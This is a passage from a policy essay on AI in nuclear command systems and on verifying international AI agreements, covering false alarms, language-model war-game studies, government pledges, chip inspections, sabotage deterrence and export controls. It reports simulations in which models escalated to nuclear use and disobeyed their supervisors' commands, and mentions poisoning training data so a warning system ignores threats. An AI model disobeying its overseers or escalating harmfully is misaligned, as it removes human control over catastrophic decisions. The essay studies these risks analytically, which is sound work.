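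Yarynich argued that Perimeter could make war less likely, because a leader who was confident of retaliation after his own death would have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This is the best argument for partial automation, and it has some force for a system that only passes launch authority to other people. But it assumes that the system will not mistake a disaster for an attack. Perimeter also gave other countries no reason for caution, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

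Each British prime minister handwrites letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the British government no longer exists. The letters are slow, but nobody can hack them, and a person still has to carry out any launch.

### False alarms and the people who doubt them

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when its computers indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction, because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov kept a false warning from reaching his superiors as a confirmed one, but he could not launch anything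 himself and they might also have doubted the report, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong.

An alarm is more likely to be false than the quality of the system suggests, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, s the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. By Bayes' theorem:

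share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that p is 1 in 10 million, f is 1 in a million, and s is so close to 1 that it makes no difference. The share is then 0.0000001 / (0.0000001 + 0.000001), or about 9 per cent. There would be ten false alarms for every real one, even though a system this good would raise a false alarm only once in about 2,700 years. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of an attack, and the answer changes greatly with them:

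| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, extremely reliable system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Peacetime, one false alarm in 20 years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7,300 | 0.07% |
| Severe crisis, extremely reliable system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
| Severe crisis, one false alarm in 20 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 88% |

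Even one false alarm in 20 years would be better than the Cold War record. In November 1979 a training exercise running on the live American warning computers looked like an attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused another false alarm. Counting the alarm on Petrov's shift, there were three serious false alarms in less than four years. The last two rows show why the same error is more dangerous in a crisis. Officers then have good statistical reason to believe the alarm, while extra flights, exercises and jamming may make false alarms more common.

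Warning centres guard against false alarms by waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the first. If satellites and radars each raised a false alarm once in a million days, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day only once in a trillion days. If the chance of a real attack on any given day were one in ten million, an alarm from both would almost certainly be real. But if one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both sensors, only 91 per cent of these joint alarms would be real, and if one in ten did, only 50 per cent would be. An AI system that merges the satellite and radar data could introduce such a common cause, because one software error would affect both.

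AI might also reduce false alarms. A program trained on enough satellite images could probably learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the Singapore research school RSIS, that a system may do well in simulations and still perform poorly in operation. They add that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and that the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

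People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's output. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen, after the batteries' software classed the aircraft as enemy missiles. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but little time and little information apart from the display. A president with six minutes and a single AI estimate would be in a similar position.

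Replacing launch crews with AI would remove another check, because officers can refuse an order they think is mistaken or unlawful, and a leader who orders a nuclear attack needs many of them to obey. Some governments may see this as a weakness, since a threat is less believable if subordinates might not carry it out. A promise that "a human" will decide does not protect the officers' role, because a state could keep that promise by having only the leader decide.

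### Nuclear war games with language models

Governments are more likely to ask AI for advice than to let it launch weapons, so researchers have tested what language models recommend in nuclear crises. Studies from 2024 found that models tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear strikes, and could be more aggressive than human experts. Those models are long out of date, but three experiments from 2026 used newer ones.

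In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Each model made only 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two, so one different result would change its percentage by about seven points.

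All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game replaced its move with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

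A larger experiment found less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country that the model advised and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use it in fewer than 2 per cent.

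The country the model advised made more difference than the wording. The average share of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found when they repeated a question is harder to defend. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

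Some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control came from the answer format. Two of them refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of answers when their only choices were yes and no. In a small follow-up, all the models could also answer "None of the above". They chose it in 14 of 24 arms control cases, and each time they proposed to cooperate under certain conditions.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether nine models would launch a nuclear attack in the last round of a board game. A nuclear-armed country faces an unarmed one, and a launch guarantees victory without any risk of retaliation. Five models launched in most runs, whether their side was losing, level or winning. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to do all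 its analysis in English, which had nothing to do with strategy, raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It reached nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and in every English run of Touchent's game. The rates differ partly because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon, while a single question offers one. Players in Payne's games could also lose by holding back, and Touchent's game was designed to reward a launch. The rates therefore reflect the experiments as much as the model, and none of them predicts what a model would advise a real government. None of the three studies had people answer the same questions for comparison.

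The instability is a better reason for concern than any single rate, because an officer who asks a model once cannot know whether a second try would have given different advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, so an instruction to wait for approval may not be enough. A launch system that physically cannot fire without a person's action would be a stronger safeguard.

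### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first joint American-Chinese statement on the subject, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The wording covers only the authorisation of nuclear use, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning, assessment and developing options, which account for most of the known plans for AI in this area.

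France and Britain have a broader policy, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That wording could include the warning data a leader sees, but it is as imprecise as the American promise of 2022. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form. SIPRI counted just over half in 2025, probably because it included only explicit promises.

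On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution quotes both the American-Chinese and the French-British wording but goes further than either by demanding human control over nuclear command as a whole. The Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they carry out these policies.

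None of the four governments whose promises the Assembly quoted voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, the three Western powers objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond command systems and to recognise that countries manage and disclose these systems differently.

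The Western objection has some merit, because better analysis could help an officer recognise a false alarm. But the resolution does not forbid AI in nuclear command, and its preamble mentions possible benefits for disarmament and verification. The nuclear powers probably disliked being asked to explain themselves at least as much as they disliked the omission. They resisted again at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May 2026, where a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was dropped from the draft before the conference failed over Iran.

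Washington and Beijing kept talking directly, and when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions nuclear weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. By 11 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had announced that the dialogue was under way, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*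 (2026).

An incident channel could let a government explain an accidental escalation at once, which a promise cannot do. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accidental escalation knew it was an accident, and its opponent saw only the action. Real governments could face the same problem if faulty software put missiles on alert. A working channel would help only if the other side believed the explanation.

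Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

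This understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers every major military operation, not only nuclear use, but its wording is weaker. An officer can be "involved" without there being human control in the sense used here. The public wording also comes from an interview with an American minister, and the official text that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. On present evidence, the 2024 statement is still the firmer commitment on nuclear weapons.

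### Why nobody can check, and why leaders might comply anyway

Suppose a missile can fire only after two officers confirm the order. A software update could let the command computer send the firing signal directly whenever its estimate of the likelihood of an attack passed a set level. Satellites would not detect the change, and the officers could still report for duty without knowing that their confirmation was no longer required.

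To detect the change, an inspector would have to read the code, confirm that the computers run it, and rule out a second path for launch orders to reach the missiles. These checks would have to be repeated after every update. No nuclear power is likely to allow such inspections, because the same knowledge could help an enemy block or forge a launch order. If the software included an advanced AI model, even full access might not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds that no current method can verify whether such a model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

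In the repeated game, if the temptation payoff T is higher than R, the reward for restraint, and others never notice a breach, a state gains by breaching no matter how much it values future payoffs. Threats of punishment don't deter it, because others can't punish a breach they don't detect. The 2024 statement and resolution 80/23 provide no penalty even for a detected breach.

However, T may be lower than R, meaning that a leader would be worse off with an automated system even when no rival had one. In that case, restraint is the better choice however long detection takes. A leader who hands the launch decision to software gives up the greatest power of the office. A malfunction could destroy the leader's own country, and a hacker or a domestic rival might take over the system.

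Two Cold War examples give this reply some support. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code from higher command. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to do the same. This required no inspectors, because the Soviet Union would benefit from locking its own weapons whether or not the Americans had told the truth. The Soviet decision to keep officers in Perimeter also suggests that leaders and generals are reluctant to let a machine make the final decision to launch.

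But self-interest keeps AI out of some steps better than others. Few leaders want software to give the launch order, so promising to leave it to humans requires little change from them. This is the kind of easy commitment that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about. The temptation to automate is strong for warning and planning, because faster warning and better options are real advantages. A government could keep its promise while its leader approved, within a few minutes, an option that AI had selected in response to an attack that AI had reported. A leader who feared being killed in a first strike might also decide that automatic retaliation was worth the risk.

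The most practical measures are therefore those a state has reason to take whether or not it trusts its rivals. It can put a physical switch in the launch circuit that no software can bypass, require warnings from sensors that share no software, and give up plans that depend on firing before the first warheads land. It can also review its command system for ways an accident, a mistake or an intruder could cause a launch. In November 2026, former American officials and Chinese experts discussed such dangers in Beijing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*. A state can conduct such a review without showing its command system to anyone, but other governments then have to trust the result.

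## Proposals to inspect AI computing or deter its misuse

Outsiders cannot see what software a nuclear command system runs, so most proposals for checking agreements on AI start with hardware. Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres that can use as much electricity as a small city. The chips are expensive, and their supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

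These features invite comparison with fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that nuclear bombs need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for chip-based inspections in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They also considered counting other inputs to large AI projects, but electricity has too many ordinary uses, and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up so little space. Inspectors could track compute, the processing power that chips supply, less intrusively.

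Plutonium is still easier to control than chips, because the amount a bomb needs stays roughly constant, while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability falls as chips and algorithms improve. If a model takes 16,000 chips and three months to train today, and the number of chips required halves every year, 1,000 chips would be enough in four years. Baker and colleagues would therefore use inspections to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. They do not expect inspections to keep any particular ability out of reach permanently.

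Because plutonium emits neutrons, inspectors under the INF Treaty could use a radiation detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No comparable instrument can distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

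### Declared and hidden computing

Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large groups of AI chips declare those chips and what they run on them. Inspectors would then have to establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did no other large job, and that the country had no hidden chips. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is only about as reliable as that check.

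The plan covers computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. This threshold exempts universities and small companies, and it limits how far a government could use inspections to pry into ordinary computing.

AI companies guard their models closely because a thief who copied one would gain the product of an enormous investment. Inspectors could therefore test a model on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that they supply and secure but that stands in a room the inspected state controls. The state would monitor everything that left the room and let out only a short answer, such as pass or fail. This comes close to the inspection Coe and Vaynman described, which reveals nothing except compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related technique, which relies on security features in the chips, to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.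 Because the company took part willingly, the trial does not show whether the technique would withstand a government determined to cheat.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers". Each full layer could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data a chip runs | Work on chips that someone has hacked | Parts exist but are probably not secure enough |
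| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encrypted data, or links the tap cannot reach | The strongest version needs new hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | How much computing the chips did | Jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error | Needs research and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Work by a small, loyal group | Usable at short notice |
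| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in employees' accounts | People who lie well | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | Messages, sites and human sources | Well-guarded work | Already in use |

A chip with suitable security features would run only approved system software and keep a signed record of its work. It could also stop working unless it regularly received permission, which would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. But whoever granted the permission could switch off another country's computers, so the plan suggests requiring several parties to agree first. The larger problem is that chip security often fails. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in 2024 in security features of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also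 each have reason to distrust chips designed by the other.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices that both sides could take apart and examine. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a training run on their own computers to check whether the results match the declaration. Power readings would then show whether the chips had done much more work than the owner declared, but these readings are imprecise, so a cheater could hide a small job among large legal ones.

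The methods that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so many people would know about a forbidden project of that size and could report it. Fewer people will know about such a project as AI takes over more of the engineering. A good whistleblower programme would also let inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which a secretive government could refuse. A large staff does not guarantee exposure, since the much larger Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years before a senior scientist defected.

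Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system. They describe a plausible defence against every evasion method they identified, but most of these defences are still only proposals. They expect cheaters to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### What random checks can find

Suppose a country declares 10,000 computing jobs in a year, 20 of them break the rules, and inspectors examine 500 at random. Each check has a 0.2 per cent chance of landing on a forbidden job, so:

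chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 20/10,000)^500 ≈ 63%

(If the inspectors never examine the same job twice, the chance is 64 per cent.) About 1,500 checks would raise it to 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden job they examine. If they recognise only four out of five, the chance with 500 checks falls to 55 per cent.

It also assumes that every forbidden job is on the list. A cheater could move some or all of them to an undeclared site:

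| Forbidden jobs at declared sites | Forbidden jobs at hidden sites | Chance that 500 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 5 | 15 | 22% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% |

If all 20 jobs ran at a hidden site, inspectors could examine every declared job without finding any of them. Iraq's nuclear material accounts balanced in the 1980s because its weapons work was similarly hidden from inspectors.

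Detection then depends on finding the site. Let q be the chance each year that other states catch the cheater. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated game, restraint pays if:

d ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If the forbidden jobs were all on the list, q would be 0.63 and a government would need a discount factor d of at least 0.61. If intelligence agencies have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden site, d must be at least 0.83. Tripling the number of checks at declared sites would not change the 0.83 minimum, so governments might do more good by spending inspection money on searching for hidden chips.

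The most direct method would be to track each AI chip from the factory until its destruction and inspect a random sample. This would work even if a cheater spread a training run over many small sites, which satellite images would probably not reveal. But the industry sold millions of chips before anyone tracked them this way. One estimate puts Nvidia's shipments for data centres at nearly four million in 2023 alone. Inspectors would have to trace many of these chips or accept that a state might have a hidden stock. Satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits would help, though a government could put a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

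### Limits on training and human control of weapons

Inspectors need different evidence to check a limit on training very capable AI than to check a rule that keeps people in control of a weapon. For a training limit, they measure how much computing a state has done and what that computing produced. For human control, they would have to know what happens between a warning and a launch, including how much time an officer has and whether the missile can fire without that officer. The capability of a state's AI does not show whether people control its weapons, since a government could obey every training limit and still let a simple program launch its missiles.

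Weapons software can also be far too small for this kind of inspection. Two thousand chips running for 60 days, near the bottom of the range the plan covers, provide 120,000 chip-days of computing. A single server with eight chips provides 2,920 chip-days in a year, about 2.4 per cent as much. A drone can steer itself with one small onboard processor. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

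Under one proposal, chip security features or network taps might also cover small-scale use of the most advanced models. Each model would stay encrypted, and only monitored chips could run it. But the armed forces would then have to install monitored chips in command bunkers, which no nuclear power lets foreigners inspect.

Limits on training could still help indirectly. A state might want one of the most capable models to combine intelligence from many sources or draft military options, and inspectors could require tests of such models before anyone used them. One test might check whether a model gives the same advice when the same crisis comes up twice. But if the state then adapted a tested model for military use, the extra training could need too little computing to count as large-scale. Inspectors of data centres could therefore learn hardly anything about what a state has put into its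 command system, even if they knew which models it had available.

### Designs for an international agency

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could do these inspections. Sam Altman of OpenAI and two colleagues suggested such an agency in 2023. Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a plan that Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024 and modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the plan would give states without the technology a reason to accept limits. It would also let a group of rich states decide who may have the technology, an inequality that critics have long seen in the nuclear rules.

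Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agency should certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The agency would check whether a government enforced the agreed standards at home, and members would refuse to trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed. These penalties would not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member could veto them. Members might still hesitate to cut trade with the United States or China. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

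The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI, published a stricter draft treaty in 2025. It would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. This low threshold would cover many more military uses, but also many ordinary organisations, and inspectors would see much more information unrelated to the treaty.

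Governments have so far asked for less than these proposals. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain thresholds of ability. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and the leaders' names. At publication, the list included Germany, Canada and South Africa but none of the nine nuclear-armed states.

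### The November 2026 call and the Paris Call

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

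According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council the next day that the possible use of AI in nuclear command was a recipe for catastrophe and that only people must decide on nuclear use. He wanted governments to work through two new UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country has a voice and an international panel of scientists. Neither can inspect a data centre or give orders to a government. His earlier deadline of 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons is about to pass unmet.

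France had gathered a smaller group two weeks earlier. In the Paris Call of 9 November, governments, researchers and companies committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of human control over AI and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies promised to provide ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

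The Dutch copy lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Russia is not on the Dutch list either, so at most two of the Security Council's five permanent members signed.

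The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak, and the text supports that view. Companies need only support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no common limit on risk and no penalties. They agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, but did not commit to creating one. The declaration does not mention armed forces. It could still produce shared tests and a record of incidents, which inspectors would need if governments later agreed on binding rules.

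### The American objection

The United States, which leads in AI, is the strongest opponent of an international agency. On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that there was no case for pausing AI development or for confining it within new global structures. He wanted each country to make its own rules and build its own understanding of the technology, according to a Turkish report of the speech (Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

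The administration has acted on this position elsewhere. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US would press the other large economies against setting up new oversight bodies. At home, Trump brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

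Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made the economic argument in June, when he said that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity rather than start from restriction (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The security argument is that inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would have the most to lose. Baker and colleagues, who favour inspections, warn that a badly designed system could cause such leaks, slow useful research and concentrate power.

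Some replies came from American companies. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for evaluation and verification. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, argued that no country could contain the risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Large companies may also like common standards because they can afford to meet them more easily than smaller rivals, but that would not refute Bengio's argument.

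Emmanuel Macron said countries must be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held the makers to account.

The American objection is a reasonable warning against giving one body control over everyone's computers. It is a weaker argument for relying on national rules alone, because those rules would give neither the United States nor China a way to learn what the other's laboratories were doing. Amodei's narrow agreements would avoid most of the dangers of central control. In 2025 Trump promised an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, so his government does not reject all international verification.

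Russia also wants national governments to keep control. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus. China is more open to the UN, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China would lose less than the United States from a common limit because it trails in AI, but it has not said publicly that foreign inspectors could enter its data centres.

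### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage would make states hold back from building AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They think a state close to building such AI could gain lasting dominance, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. The three call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction.

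The idea is attractive because it accounts for the limits of institutions and does not require an agency, a treaty or the consent of a permanent member of the Security Council. The same strategy includes steps to make the threat less dangerous, such as building data centres far from cities and eventually allowing inspections.

The threat works only if both sides judge the situation in roughly the same way. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would bring it a decisive lead, s the chance that sabotage would stop the project, L the loss if the project succeeded, and C the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. A state gains by attacking if:

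p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.5. The state should attack if it thinks p is above 0.4. If it believes p is 0.6 but the rival honestly puts it at 0.1, the rival will not expect an attack, so the threat will not deter it. If the rival can move the work elsewhere or rebuild quickly, s might be only 0.1. The left-hand side then cannot exceed 10, which is less than C, so nobody should believe the threat.

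Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an "observability problem", because a government may miss a rival's advance or see one that is not there. A better algorithm can matter as much as a larger data centre, but satellites cannot photograph an algorithm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND worried that threats of attack could make a crisis between great powers more dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits, and that a government may hold back if it faces a serious risk of attack, even if the attack is not certain.

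The reply is partly right, since nuclear threats have also been vague. But a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to strike first, based on a forecast. Sabotage is therefore more like Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor, which drove Iraq's work into secrecy, than like Cold War deterrence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly soon. Both cases suggest that sabotage delays a determined government and sometimes leaves other countries knowing less about its work.

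Sabotage and inspection also interfere with each other. If states declare the locations of their data centres to inspectors, attackers can use the same information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues accept this risk and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But unlike the weapons at those bases, a data centre cannot survive an attack or be used to retaliate. If governments openly plan to attack data centres, others will have more reason to hide theirs, and hidden sites are the hardest weakness in an inspection system to fix.

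The threat of sabotage is close to useless against AI-controlled nuclear weapons. A rival could reach the launch software only by attacking the command system, and the system's owner might mistake that attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the only measure here that governments already use on a large scale. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of chipmaking machines. Because few companies supply these products, a small number of governments could impose limits without China's agreement.

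Hendrycks and his co-authors want such controls to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and hostile states. Advocates of inspections value the controls because keeping AI chips in cooperating countries leaves inspectors fewer places to search and lets governments offer access to chips in return for compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use their chips could eventually replace some outright bans, allowing suppliers to sell more without helping foreign armed forces.

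Smugglers evade the controls, however. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because so little is known about where the chips are. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which would narrow the range and could later help treaty inspectors. If the United States imposed this requirement alone, China would probably see it as a way to spy or commit sabotage.

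American policy has also changed often. The Trump administration scrapped a worldwide licensing system in May 2025, four months after the Biden administration had introduced it. It stopped Nvidia from selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China in April 2025, then allowed the sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Rivals have little reason to limit themselves when one government can lift its limits for money.

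Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would fall outside any register American companies kept. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem when states learned to enrich uranium themselves, but most of those states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on the material they made. China has accepted no such safeguards on its chips. Even a complete embargo would do little to restrict launch software, which China could run on processors it already makes.
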